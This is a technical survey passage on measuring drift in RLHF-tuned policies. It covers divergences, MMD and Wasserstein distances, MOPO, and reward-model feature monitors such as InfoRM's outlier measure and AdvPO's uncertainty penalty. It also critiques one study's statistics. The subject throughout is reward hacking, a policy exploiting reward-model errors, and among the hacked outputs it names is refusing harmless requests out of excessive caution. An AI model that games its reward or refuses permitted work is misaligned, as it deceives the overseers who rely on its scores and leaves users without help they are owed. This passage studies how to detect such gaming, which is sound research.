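The difference shows when a density ratio is infinite. Many systems sample with a cutoff that drops the least likely tokens, which gives some responses zero probability. If the judges compared only responses sampled this way, and the tuned policy can write one that the cutoff excludes, KL and chi-squared from the judged data are infinite. Total variation cannot exceed 2, and the Wasserstein distance depends on how far the new response is from the old ones.

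### The two drifts again

Total variation does badly on the two example drifts. On this scale, it is 1.998 for Drift A (the harmless phrasing) and 0.02 for Drift B (the overrated outputs). If errors span at most 100 points, the average error can change by at most 99.9 points in Drift A and 1.0 point in Drift B. The bound for Drift B is exact, but the bound for Drift A is much looser than the chi-squared bound of 3.16 points, because total variation doesn't account for how rarely the reward model errs on the reference's responses.

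The Wasserstein distance can rank the two drifts correctly. In an embedding where the phrasing moves a response by 0.1 units and the overrated outputs lie 100 units from everything else, the distance is about 0.1 for Drift A and 1 for Drift B. If the reward model's error changes by at most one point per unit, the corresponding bounds are about 0.1 points and 1 point.

But this depends on the embedding. If the overrated outputs lie only 5 units from ordinary responses, the error has to change by 20 points per unit to reach 100 points there. Applying that slope everywhere gives a bound of 2 points for Drift A and still 1 point for Drift B, so Drift A, the harmless one, looks worse again. Small edits that fool a reward model cause this problem for the Wasserstein distance because they force a large slope, which loosens the bound for every other change.

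### Bounded linear rewards

For linear rewards, the metric has a simple formula. If the error in the weights is a vector of length at most $B$, the average error can change by at most

$$\gamma = B\,\lVert\Delta\rVert,$$

where $\Delta$ is the policy's average features minus those of the judged responses. With $B = 1$, this is the MMD for the kernel $k(x,y) = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)$.

The covariance-scaled shift $\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}$ is also an integral probability metric, but its test set is the linear functions whose root-mean-square gap on judged pairs is at most 1. This limits the weights most tightly in the directions where the judgments are most informative, while the plain version limits them equally in all directions.

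In the earlier example, one policy raised length by 2 units and another raised hedging by 0.5. Hedging varies much less than length across the judged pairs. The table's values for the plain metric are based on a weight error with norm at most 1, and those for the scaled metric are based on an error of 0.1 points on judged gaps.

| | Length +2 | Hedging +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain metric | 2 | 0.5 |
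| Covariance-scaled shift | 2 | 5 |
| Bound from the plain metric | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| Bound from the scaled shift | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |

The plain metric ranks the longer answers as the larger drift because it doesn't account for how much the judges have already revealed about length. Unlike the scaled shift, it also depends on units. Counting length in words instead of hundreds of words multiplies the length part of the shift by 100, unless the limit on the weights is changed to match.

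The plain metric is more useful for features that the judgments never tested. If no judged response contained an emoji and the policy now uses two per answer, the scaled shift is infinite. If the weight error is at most 1 point per emoji, the plain metric gives a bound of 2 points. The 1-point limit has to come from something other than the judgments, such as a penalty on large weights during training.

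### Divergences with restricted discriminators

An f-divergence can also be written as a search over functions. For KL, the formula is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = \sup_g \Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \ln \mathbb{E}_\mu[e^{g}]\Big\}.$$

The function $g$ acts as a discriminator, so it should be high on the policy's outputs and low on the judged responses. If $g$ is unrestricted, the best choice is the log density ratio. Limiting $g$ to a smaller set $\Gamma$ gives a restricted divergence, which can't exceed the full one.

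*(f,Γ)-Divergences* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2020) extends this construction to general f-divergences and shows that the result is never larger than the ordinary f-divergence or the integral probability metric with the same test functions. Under some technical conditions, multiplying every function in $\Gamma$ by a growing constant recovers the f-divergence. Shrinking the functions towards zero, and rescaling the result to match, recovers the integral probability metric.

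The example drifts show both limits. Here $\Gamma$ contains all functions whose values span at most a given range.

| Range | Drift A, metric | Drift A, restricted KL | Drift B, metric | Drift B, restricted KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 4.86 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

As with the coverage coefficient, the drifts are put in the right order only if the class excludes functions that respond to the phrasing, and limiting the functions' range is never enough.

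Birrell and colleagues also give the restricted divergence an interpretation in two stages:

$$D_f^{\Gamma}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = \inf_{\eta}\Big\{D_f(\eta\,\|\,\mu) + \gamma_\Gamma(\pi,\eta)\Big\}.$$

The first stage reweights responses that $\mu$ already contains, and an ordinary divergence measures this change. The second stage moves probability from the resulting distribution $\eta$ to the policy's own responses, and the integral probability metric measures this move. A policy that writes close paraphrases of judged responses can therefore have a small restricted divergence even if its KL is infinite.

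The definition again implies a bound on error. For any $g$ in $\Gamma$, the policy's average of $g$ is at most the restricted KL plus $\ln\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^g]$. Taking $g$ to be the reward error multiplied by 0.092 bounds the average error under Drift B at one point, and this bound is exact. But the second term depends on outputs that occur once in a million responses, so a developer would have the same trouble estimating it as estimating the error variance.

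### The discrepancy distance

Domain adaptation is the problem of training a predictor on labeled data from one source and using it on another. For this problem, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, define a distance whose test functions are the losses between pairs of predictors. With the reward class $\mathcal{R}$ as the set of predictors and a loss $L$, the discrepancy distance is

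$$\mathrm{disc}_L(\pi,\mu) = \max_{f,g\in\mathcal{R}} \Big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[L(f,g)] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[L(f,g)]\Big|.$$

If the true reward $r^\star$ is in the class, it is one of the functions that $g$ can stand for. For a reward model $\hat r$, with absolute error as the loss, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|\hat r-r^\star| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\mu|\hat r-r^\star| + \mathrm{disc}_L(\pi,\mu).$$

Mansour and colleagues' general bound adds terms for the errors of the best predictors in the class, which matter when $r^\star$ lies outside it.

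This bound adds the drift to the training error, whereas a bound from a coverage coefficient multiplies the training error by that coefficient. For a reward model with an average error of 0.1 points on its judged data and a policy at a discrepancy distance of 0.5, the bound is 0.6 points. If better judgments cut the training error to 0.01, the bound falls only to 0.51, while the coverage bound would fall by a factor of ten. The discrepancy distance shrinks only if the new judgments also rule out part of the reward class. However, it stays finite for bounded rewards even if the judged data omit some responses.

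Mansour and colleagues point out that the discrepancy distance can be zero for two different distributions, even with bounded linear functions. For example, suppose a single feature equals −1 in every judged response and +1 in every policy output. A linear reward function with a weight error of 1 is wrong by −1 on the judged responses and by +1 on the policy outputs. The size of the error is the same on both, so the discrepancy distance is zero. But the signed average error has risen by two points, and the proxy reward overstates the policy's quality. A developer worried about overrated outputs therefore needs test functions that keep the sign of the error.

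### What restriction gives up

A zero integral probability metric means only that two distributions agree on the average of every test function, whereas a zero KL divergence means that they are equal. With the linear kernel, a policy that hedges heavily in half its answers and not at all in the rest has zero MMD from one that always hedges moderately. A reward model linear in hedging gives both policies the same average score, but a reader might much prefer the moderate one.

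*Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) notes that with a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Small sets of neural networks can also distinguish any two distributions. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) shows that a set of discriminators does this if weighted sums of its members can approximate every bounded continuous function.

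But a distance that is never zero between different distributions can still be close to zero. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, study networks that learn to generate images by trying to fool a discriminator. They prove that, for discriminators with $p$ parameters, a distribution over only about $p/\varepsilon^2$ distinct examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, can come within $\varepsilon$ of a far more varied one. Measured this way, a policy that has collapsed onto a limited set of responses could therefore appear almost unchanged.

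If the reward error is one of the test functions, or a modest multiple of one, the collapsed policy has nearly the same average error as before, although users may miss the variety. Otherwise, the average error could have changed a lot even if the measured distance is small.

### Estimating the distance from samples

An integral probability metric can be estimated from two samples of responses, without their probabilities. This is an advantage when the judged responses came from several models or from people. With policy responses $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and judged responses $y_1,\dots,y_m$, the standard unbiased estimate of squared MMD, as *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives it, is

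$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq i'} k(x_i,x_{i'}) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j\neq j'} k(y_j,y_{j'}) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

The estimate of squared maximum mean discrepancy is the sum of the average similarities within each sample, minus twice the average similarity between the samples. For two samples of 1,000 responses, this takes about two million similarity scores. The responses in both samples should come from the same mix of prompts, or the estimate will also reflect differences between the prompts.

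The number of samples needed depends heavily on the test functions. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that, for a bounded kernel, the error of the MMD estimate shrinks as $m^{-1/2}$ with sample size $m$, regardless of dimension. For the Wasserstein distance in $d > 2$ dimensions, their guaranteed rate is $m^{-1/d}$. Halving that error bound takes $2^d$ times as many samples, which is 1,024 times as many in 10 dimensions and a 1,234-digit multiple in the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama model's internal vector.

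This slowness is a property of the distance itself. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) describes convergence as getting exponentially worse with dimension. Arora and colleagues give the example of a high-dimensional normal distribution whose points lie about one unit from the center. A sample of any practical size is at a Wasserstein distance of at least 1.1 from the distribution it came from, so two batches from the same policy could appear to show a large drift. Convergence is faster for some distributions, and *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that the rate can also change radically as the sample grows.

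Total variation is even harder to estimate from samples alone. Two batches of long responses will usually have no response in common, so comparing their frequencies gives the maximum distance even if both came from the same policy. Total variation is easy to estimate with access to both models' probabilities, because it equals twice the average of $\max(0,\,1-1/w)$ over the policy's responses, where $w$ is the density ratio. No single response can dominate that average, because every term lies between 0 and 1.

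When the largest gap between the two averages has no convenient formula, one can train a discriminator network to make the gap as large as possible. Arora and colleagues prove that a sample size roughly proportional to $p/\varepsilon^2$, where $p$ is the number of discriminator parameters, is enough for the estimate to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 400,000 responses for a linear discriminator on 4,096 features and 700 billion for a full 7-billion-parameter network. The linear discriminator needs fewer responses if its weight vector has bounded norm, because the MMD rate then applies.

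The gap should be measured on fresh responses, because a discriminator can memorize the ones it trained on. An imperfect discriminator understates the distance there on average, so a low reading may just mean that the discriminator needed more training.

### Choosing a kernel and an embedding

MMD can fail to detect a drift despite its good convergence rate. The width of the Gaussian kernel sets how close two responses must be to count as similar. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) describes a common rule of setting the width to the median distance between sampled points.

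With this rule, small shifts become harder to detect as dimensions are added. If two normal distributions differ by one standard deviation along a single coordinate, their squared MMD is about 0.028 in 10 dimensions and about 0.0003 in 1,000. The estimate is still accurate in absolute terms, but the value it must distinguish from zero is much smaller. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) examines this loss of power in high dimensions.

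A kernel for text usually works on an embedding, a vector that represents the response. If the embedding mainly captures topic, the measured distance may hardly change when a policy starts giving wrong answers on the same topics. If it captures style, Drift A would produce a large distance. Choosing an embedding therefore means assuming which differences can affect the reward error, and a general-purpose text embedding comes with no evidence for that assumption.

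### MOPO

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) uses an integral probability metric to justify a penalty in offline reinforcement learning. It learns a model of how an environment responds to actions, then trains a policy inside that model. The policy can exploit errors in the learned environment much as a language model exploits errors in a reward model.

The analysis breaks the error in predicted return into steps and, at each step, compares the average future reward after the learned model's next state with the average after the real next state. If the function that assigns future reward to states is at most $c$ times a test function, the difference is at most $c$ times the metric between the two next-state distributions. The metric is total variation if rewards are bounded, or the Wasserstein distance under a smoothness assumption that Yu and colleagues say is generally impossible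 to verify in their setting.

Let $u(s,a)$ be an upper bound on that metric in state $s$ after action $a$. MOPO trains on the reward minus $\lambda u(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ is $c$ times the discount factor. The penalized return in the learned environment is then a lower bound on the true return. The best policy under this objective falls short of any other policy by at most $2\lambda$ times the total $u$ that the other policy accumulates in the learned environment.

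Computing $u$ would require the real environment's dynamics. Yu and colleagues instead use the largest predicted standard deviation among several learned models, and acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee. With this substitute, MOPO had the highest average score on 6 of 12 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of simulated control tasks. It did not have the highest score on any of the three "medium" datasets, each of which came from a single partly trained policy.

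MOPO also did well when the policy had to behave differently from the data. In one task, a simulated cheetah had to jump, but the data came from policies trained only to run. MOPO earned 4,017 points, against 1,809 for the best episode in the data and 1,070 for the best of three methods that kept the policy close to the data. Those three methods were BEAR, which compares the policy's actions with those in the data using MMD, and two versions of BRAC, which make the same comparison using MMD or KL.

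These results support penalizing estimated model error instead of distance from the data. They provide little evidence about how well integral probability metrics measure drift, because MOPO never computes one. The errors were also mainly in the environment's dynamics, and the experiments did not test whether a metric predicts when a learned reward model fails.

### Wasserstein penalties for language models

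*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty in RLHF with a Wasserstein distance between next-token distributions. Its motivating example is a picture of a small cat, for which the reference policy answers "cat", one tuned policy "kitten" and another "table". KL and other f-divergences are the same for both changes, but the Wasserstein distance is smaller for "kitten".

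The distance between two tokens is the straight-line distance between their vectors in the reference policy's embedding table. Computing the exact Wasserstein distance at every position would be too slow, so Na and colleagues use the Sinkhorn distance, a smoothed version computed by repeatedly rescaling a matrix. They keep only the 128 most likely tokens from each policy, plus the sampled one, and the 512 nearest neighbors of each token. The calculation assigns a penalty to every token, and training subtracts the sampled token's penalty from the reward. Each training step takes 2.5% longer than with KL.

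An argument like MOPO's connects this penalty to reward error. Let $V$ be the expected reward error on the finished response if the reference policy writes everything after the next token. If $V$ changes by at most $L$ points per unit of distance between candidate tokens, then tuning changes the average error by at most $L$ times the exact Wasserstein distance, summed over positions in the policy's responses. This bound may be loose because $L$ may have to be large. Two numbers can have similar embeddings, yet changing a dose from 10 to 100 milligrams can turn a good answer into a dangerous one.

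With Gemma-2B, a small open model, GPT-4 preferred the Wasserstein-trained policy to the KL-trained one in 60.8% of comparisons on summarization and 61.6% on dialogue. Each figure comes from five rounds of 50 sampled prompts. The advantage was smaller with a 7-billion-parameter model, at 53.2% on summarization. The method was also sensitive to how accurately it computed the distance, and cutting the number of rescaling steps from 10 to 5 lowered the summarization figure to 32.8%.

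Better protection from reward model errors can't fully explain these gains. The Wasserstein penalty also raised the share of programming problems solved on the first attempt from 8.32% to 8.79%, and the reward on that task came from compiling and running the code, not from a learned reward model.

The Wasserstein and KL penalties had a correlation of 0.917 during the summarization runs, so a developer watching either one would have seen much the same trend. The Wasserstein penalty correlated more strongly than KL with a separate measure of similarity in meaning, but its correlations were still weak, at 0.22 on summarization and 0.17 on dialogue.

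In their main experiments, Na and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance only as a penalty and do not track a gold reward to see whether a rising distance signals overoptimization earlier or more reliably than KL. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses MMD to compare the scores of proxy and gold reward models, not to measure drift in the policy's outputs. Lambert observes that many alternatives to the KL penalty have appeared in RLHF research and then disappeared in the next generation of models.

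## The case for measuring shift in the reward model's features

Every neural reward model computes its score from an internal vector, which could serve as the embedding needed to measure distance between texts. Two responses with the same vector get the same score, so a change in the policy that does not alter these vectors cannot change the proxy reward. Measuring drift in this feature space also takes little extra compute, because the reward model computes the vector anyway.

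The usual method is to describe where a set of familiar responses lies in the feature space, then measure how unusual the policy's responses are by comparison. Researchers disagree about which features to use, which responses count as familiar, and whether to measure the shift in the average response or count the unusual ones.

### Compressing the features

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model called InfoRM, whose features are meant to keep only information that bears on preferences. A language model with an extra layer turns each response $y$ into a mean $m(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$ for each of 128 or 256 features. InfoRM then draws the feature vector $z = m(y) + s(y)\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise, and a small network $g$ turns $z$ into a score. For each judged pair, training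 maximizes

$$\ln\sigma\big(g(z_w)-g(z_l)\big) \;-\; \beta\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid y_w)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid y_l)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry objective. The second, known as an information bottleneck, penalizes every feature that differs from pure noise. Here $\beta$ sets the strength of this information penalty and is unrelated to the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

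Suppose a feature has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on some property of the response, and a standard deviation of 1. Its KL divergence from the noise distribution is 0.5 nats per response. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value that worked best for Miao and colleagues, it costs 0.1 per pair. The feature is worth keeping only if it lowers the Bradley-Terry loss by more than that. (Guessing at random gives a loss of 0.69.)

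The bottleneck could help with Drift A. If the harmless phrasing doesn't help predict the judgments, the bottleneck's penalty favors dropping it from the features, which would remove the drift from the measurement. But the penalty applies only to judged responses, so it doesn't control how the features react to a phrasing that none of those responses contain.

The bottleneck also keeps anything that predicts the judges' choices, including information that reflects their biases. If judges favor long answers, keeping information about length can improve prediction enough to outweigh the bottleneck's penalty. In practice, though, policies trained with InfoRM wrote shorter answers than policies trained with an ordinary reward model.

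### From distances to a share of outliers

Miao and colleagues turn these features into a drift measure in five steps:

1. Collect responses from the reference policy and the tuned policy, and compute the InfoRM features of both. (In practice, they also apply a mapping that preserves local differences between responses.)
2. Compute the mean $m_0$ and covariance $S_0$ of the reference policy's features, using a filter that keeps only samples in a high-probability region, so that the features are closer to normal.
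3. For each response from the tuned policy, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $d^2 = (z-m_0)^\top S_0^{-1}(z-m_0)$. This measures how far the response is from the center of the reference responses, scaled by how much they vary in each direction.
4. Compare $d^2$ with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom per feature. This gives a p-value, the probability that a response from the reference policy would be at least as far out.
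5. Report the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01. This share is the Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP.

With 128 features, a typical reference response has a $d^2$ of about 128 (a distance of 11.3), and the cutoff is about 168 (a distance of 13.0). Reference responses therefore lie in a thin shell around the center, with almost none near the center. The test only flags responses beyond the cutoff, so a policy that gave nearly the same bland answer to every prompt could have a MOP of zero if that answer lay near the center.

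If the features are normally distributed, about 1% of reference responses are outliers. If they have heavier tails, the share is higher, and removing extreme values in step 2 raises it further by shrinking the estimated covariance. A developer can avoid relying on the chi-squared distribution by setting the cutoff at the 99th percentile of distances for a fresh sample of reference responses.

The small number of features makes the covariance matrix easier to estimate. A covariance matrix for 128 features has 8,256 distinct entries, while one for the 4,096 features of a Llama reward model has about 8.4 million. With fewer than 4,096 responses, the larger matrix has no inverse unless one adds a constant to its diagonal.

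### MOP during training

Miao and colleagues tracked MOP while they tuned Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using three sets of prompts. When they trained against an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. It stayed low throughout when they used InfoRM with a penalty on the distance MOP is based on. They repeated the measurement on fifteen datasets for Llama2-7B and saw the same pattern. For the other three models, they used the full fifteen datasets only to compare responses before and after tuning.

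MOP rose as outliers appeared in plots of the feature space, but MOP counts nearly the same thing, so this confirms little. The low MOP under the distance penalty is also partly a direct result of the penalty, which discouraged large distances during training. GPT-4's comparisons of the tuned and reference policies' responses are better evidence. With the ordinary reward model, the tuned policy's win rate fell markedly late in training.

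GPT-4 also labeled individual responses as hacked or normal, using a prompt that listed three faults: severe repetition, refusing harmless requests out of excessive caution, and straying far from the question. Across all four models and fifteen datasets, the hacked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the normal ones. The results show that MOP detects these familiar kinds of failure. A fluent, relevant answer with an invented fact would have none of these three faults, so the experiment doesn't test whether such answers are also outliers.

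### Limits of the detector

On Llama2-7B with prompts from AlpacaFarm, a standard instruction-following test set, only Mahalanobis distance separated the hacked responses from the others. The groups overlapped heavily with Euclidean distance, and nearly all responses had values close to zero with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors. This comparison covers one model and one dataset, but the result makes sense because Mahalanobis distance, like the covariance-scaled shift in the linear theory, gives more weight to directions in which the comparison data hardly vary.

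The features matter at least as much. When Miao and colleagues plotted responses in the feature space of an ordinary reward model, the outliers were scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacking. They conclude that MOP works only in InfoRM's feature space. A developer who tunes against an ordinary reward model would therefore have to train an InfoRM model as a separate monitor, as Miao and colleagues did for their baseline runs. MOP would then measure outliers in the monitor's features, which may not capture the flaw that the policy is exploiting.

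MOP also measures distance from the reference policy instead of from the reward model's training data. In these experiments, the reference policies were fine-tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, while the reward models learned from Anthropic's existing datasets of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Average shift or outlier share

MOP evaluates each response separately, while the class-relative coefficient for linear rewards depends only on the policy's average features, so the two measures can rank drifts differently.

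For the example drifts, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of 128 normally distributed features, and scores under the reference policy have a standard deviation of 5 points. In Drift B, the overrated outputs score about 100 points above average, which is 20 standard deviations. Their Mahalanobis distance from the center is therefore at least 20, because it is never smaller than the number of standard deviations in any single direction. Suppose also that Drift A's phrasing moves each response by 2 standard deviations along one feature.

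| | Shift in the average, in standard deviations | Share with p < 0.01 | Share with p < 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| Drift A | 2 | 2.0% | 0.03% |
| Drift B | 0.2 | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Drift A, the harmless one, has ten times the average shift of Drift B, but the two are tied at MOP's usual cutoff. Only the stricter cutoff separates them clearly, because Drift B's outliers are extreme, while Drift A pushes a few more ordinary responses just past the usual one.

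The average shift in Drift B is also hard to measure. With 1,000 responses and no drift, chance alone puts the average of 128 features about 0.36 standard deviations from the center. Drift B raises that to about 0.41. The same 1,000 responses would contain about ten of the overrated outputs, all far beyond either cutoff. But a batch of 64 responses would contain none about half the time.

An outlier count is therefore better for detecting rare, extreme errors, and an average shift is better for detecting small changes that affect every response. Neither would help if Drift B's outputs were terrible responses with ordinary scores. The reward model would still overrate them by 100 points, but their features could match those of good responses, and no measure based only on those features could then distinguish the two.

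### Uncertainty from the last layer

Another approach measures unfamiliarity relative to the judged data. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the vector $e(y)$ that feeds an ordinary reward model's final linear layer. They define the uncertainty of a response's score as

$$U(y) = b\,\sqrt{e(y)^\top M^{-1} e(y)}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e(y_i)\,e(y_i)^\top,$$

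where the sum runs over every judged response, whether it won or lost. The constant $b$ sets the width of the confidence interval, and $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible.

Because $M$ is a sum, the uncertainty shrinks as the data grow. If the feature vectors of 10,000 judged responses all point in one direction, a new response whose feature vector has the same direction and length has an uncertainty of about $b/100$. With 1,000,000 judged responses, it would be $b/1000$. A Mahalanobis distance stays the same however many responses went into the covariance.

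Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the reward model's error on a response is at most $U(y)$ plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, using the same neural tangent kernel approximation that Li, Zhan and colleagues use to bound the coverage coefficient. One can invert $M$ in advance, so with 4,096 features, computing $U(y)$ takes about 17 million multiplications per response, far fewer than the reward model needs to score it.

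One weakness of the formula is that it sums over individual responses, while the judgments constrain only differences between them. If a feature equals 1 in every judged response, the judgments provide no information about its weight. But if that feature is 0 in a new response, it adds nothing to $e(y)$, so $U$ does not reflect that the response is unusual in this respect. A matrix built from differences between paired responses, like the one in Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's linear theory, would correctly show this direction as unexplored.

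Zhang and colleagues tested the measure using a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model and 7-billion-parameter proxy and policy models. During PPO training on dialogue and summarization, they recorded the proxy reward, gold reward and uncertainty of the policy's responses every ten steps. Uncertainty rose as the gap between the two rewards widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, similar in total size to the single proxy, did worse. On summarization, the disagreement among its members did not rise steadily with the gap, even with five models instead of three.

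This is good evidence that features can carry a usable signal, but anything that rises during training would correlate with a gap that also rises during training. KL divergence usually rises too, and the test compares the new measure with ensembles, not with KL.

The result can be reconciled with Miao and colleagues' finding that outliers in an ordinary reward model's features don't reliably indicate hacking, because the two experiments use the features differently. Zhang and colleagues compare responses with the judged data and follow the trend over training, whereas Miao and colleagues compare them with the reference policy and try to identify individual hacked responses. A noisy measure can follow a trend well when averaged over many responses and still misclassify individual ones.

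### Penalizing each response or the whole policy

Both groups also use their measures as penalties. Miao and colleagues reduce each response's reward by $\gamma$ times its Mahalanobis distance. Small shifts add little to this penalty. With 128 features, moving a typical response by 2 standard deviations along one feature raises its distance only from 11.3 to 11.5, while moving it by 20 raises the distance to 23.

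The penalty can still fail to stop Drift B. In the linear example, each standard deviation that a response moves in the direction of higher scores raises the score by 5 points and the penalty by at most $\gamma$ points. If $\gamma$ is below 5, the penalized reward keeps rising however far the response moves.

In GPT-4's comparisons on Llama2-7B, InfoRM with this penalty beat InfoRM with a KL penalty by 57.0% to 13.0% on helpfulness prompts and 30.0% to 24.2% on harmlessness prompts, with the rest tied. It also beat InfoRM with no penalty, by 28.2% to 24.2% on helpfulness and 39.2% to 16.3% on harmlessness. Most of the helpfulness advantage over KL therefore seems to come from restricting the policy less. Protection from hacking matters more on harmlessness, where InfoRM alone had not eliminated it.

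Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvPO, penalizes the policy as a whole. Like Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's method, it trains the policy against the least favorable plausible weights, which in AdvPO are those of the final layer. The resulting penalty is a form of average shift, $b\sqrt{\Delta^\top M^{-1}\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in average features between the policy's responses and a set of acceptable reference responses.

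Suppose half of a policy's responses lie 3 units above the average on some feature and half lie 3 units below. If the reward model's weight on that feature is wrong, the error raises the reward of one half and lowers that of the other by the same amount, so the policy's average reward is correct. AdvPO applies no penalty for this feature. A penalty computed for each response would penalize all of them, as if the weight could be too high and too low at once.

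Miao and colleagues present a proof that their penalty is equivalent to training against the worst plausible reward function. The proof equates the worst case for the whole policy with the average of each response's worst case, but the two can differ. Their penalty corresponds to the average, which is more cautious. The proof also assumes that the judged responses came from the reference policy, which was not true in their experiments.

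Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less conservative than penalizing each response separately. In evaluations that combined GPT-4 with human labeling, AdvPO beat a version that applied the same uncertainty to each response separately, 36.0% to 24.5% on dialogue and 67.0% to 30.0% on summarization. However, AdvPO also used reference responses. Without them, it lost to the full method 74.0% to 17.0% on summarization, so much of its advantage there may come from good reference summaries.

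### Later uncertainty estimates

There are now many ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several of them, including groups of small networks that share one frozen language model and a Bayesian method, the Laplace approximation, applied to the final linear layer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the Laplace approximation replaces $M$ with

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\delta_i\delta_i^\top,$$

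where $\delta_i$ is the difference in features between the two responses in pair $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted chance that the first one wins. This avoids the weakness in Zhang and colleagues' formula, because a feature that never differs within a pair adds nothing to the sum. It also gives less weight to easy comparisons. A pair with a 99% favorite counts about one twenty-fifth as much as an even one.

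In *RewardUQ*'s comparison, the size of the underlying model and its starting point affected the results more than anything else. Most earlier work started from general-purpose language models, and *RewardUQ* suggests that it could have done better with models already tuned for reward modeling. The comparison measured accuracy and calibration on preference data, so it doesn't establish which method would best track errors as a policy drifts.

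A reward model's uncertainty estimates can be calibrated on familiar data and still become unreliable as the policy drifts. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict a range for each response's reward. They then use held-out ratings to adjust the ranges so that they contain the true value at least, say, 90% of the time. During GRPO training, responses with wide ranges have less influence on the policy. In their example, a padded answer to a request for a brief tip scores 20 and a concise one scores 8. The average for the group of responses is 9, so ordinary GRPO would discourage the concise answer.

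The 90% guarantee assumes that the policy's responses and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same distribution. Drift A shows how the guarantee can fail when they aren't. The reference uses the phrasing in one response in 1,000, so the ranges could be wrong for every such response and still be right more than 90% of the time on held-out data. They would then always be wrong once the policy uses the phrasing in every response. Pan and colleagues' method may still work well in practice, but its guarantee doesn't cover the responses that matter most for overoptimization.

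### Closer to the data but less certain

One experiment appears to contradict the idea that responses near the training data are safer. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at penalty strengths of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then tuned each version against the average score of three small reward models trained on UltraFeedback. They used accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, as the true reward.

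| DPO penalty | Cosine distance from the UltraFeedback average | Disagreement among reward models | Measured damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| Middle | in between | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| High | about 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The policy trained with the strongest penalty wrote responses closest to the average of the reward model's training data. Yet the reward models' scores differed most on these responses, and the measured damage was greatest. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that cautious initial training can make later reward hacking worse.

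The evidence for this is weak, starting with the statistics. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation between penalty strength and damage, with p < 0.05. But three conditions can come in only six orders, so a perfectly increasing order would arise by chance one time in six, and no rank test on three conditions can reach 0.05. The standard approximation returns a p-value of zero whenever the correlation is exactly 1, even with very few data points, which may explain the value of 0.0000 in one of the paper's plots.

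The damage measure has more serious problems. It divides proxy reward and true reward by their absolute starting values, subtracts the true-reward ratio from the proxy-reward ratio, and adds up the positive differences over training. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds about 0.0000001 to each starting value. If a run starts with no correct answers and later gets 36% right, the true-reward ratio is about 3 million. The low-penalty run did swing to about −3 million, which suggests that something like this happened.

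A starting accuracy of zero would also distort the totals. If accuracy stayed at zero and a positive proxy reward never changed, the total would still grow by one unit of damage per step. So totals such as 31.1 and 145.8 can't be compared without knowing where each run started.

Sahoo and colleagues also misinterpret the sign of the difference. They observe that it was negative for most of training and describe this as the proxy overestimating true performance. Under the paper's own definition, a negative difference means that true reward has grown more than proxy reward, relative to their starting values.

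The mechanism they propose doesn't fit their data well either. They argue that a stronger DPO penalty makes responses less varied, but the three policies had almost the same entropy before the second stage, between 0.81 and 0.82. Their proof also shows entropy rising with the penalty, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support.

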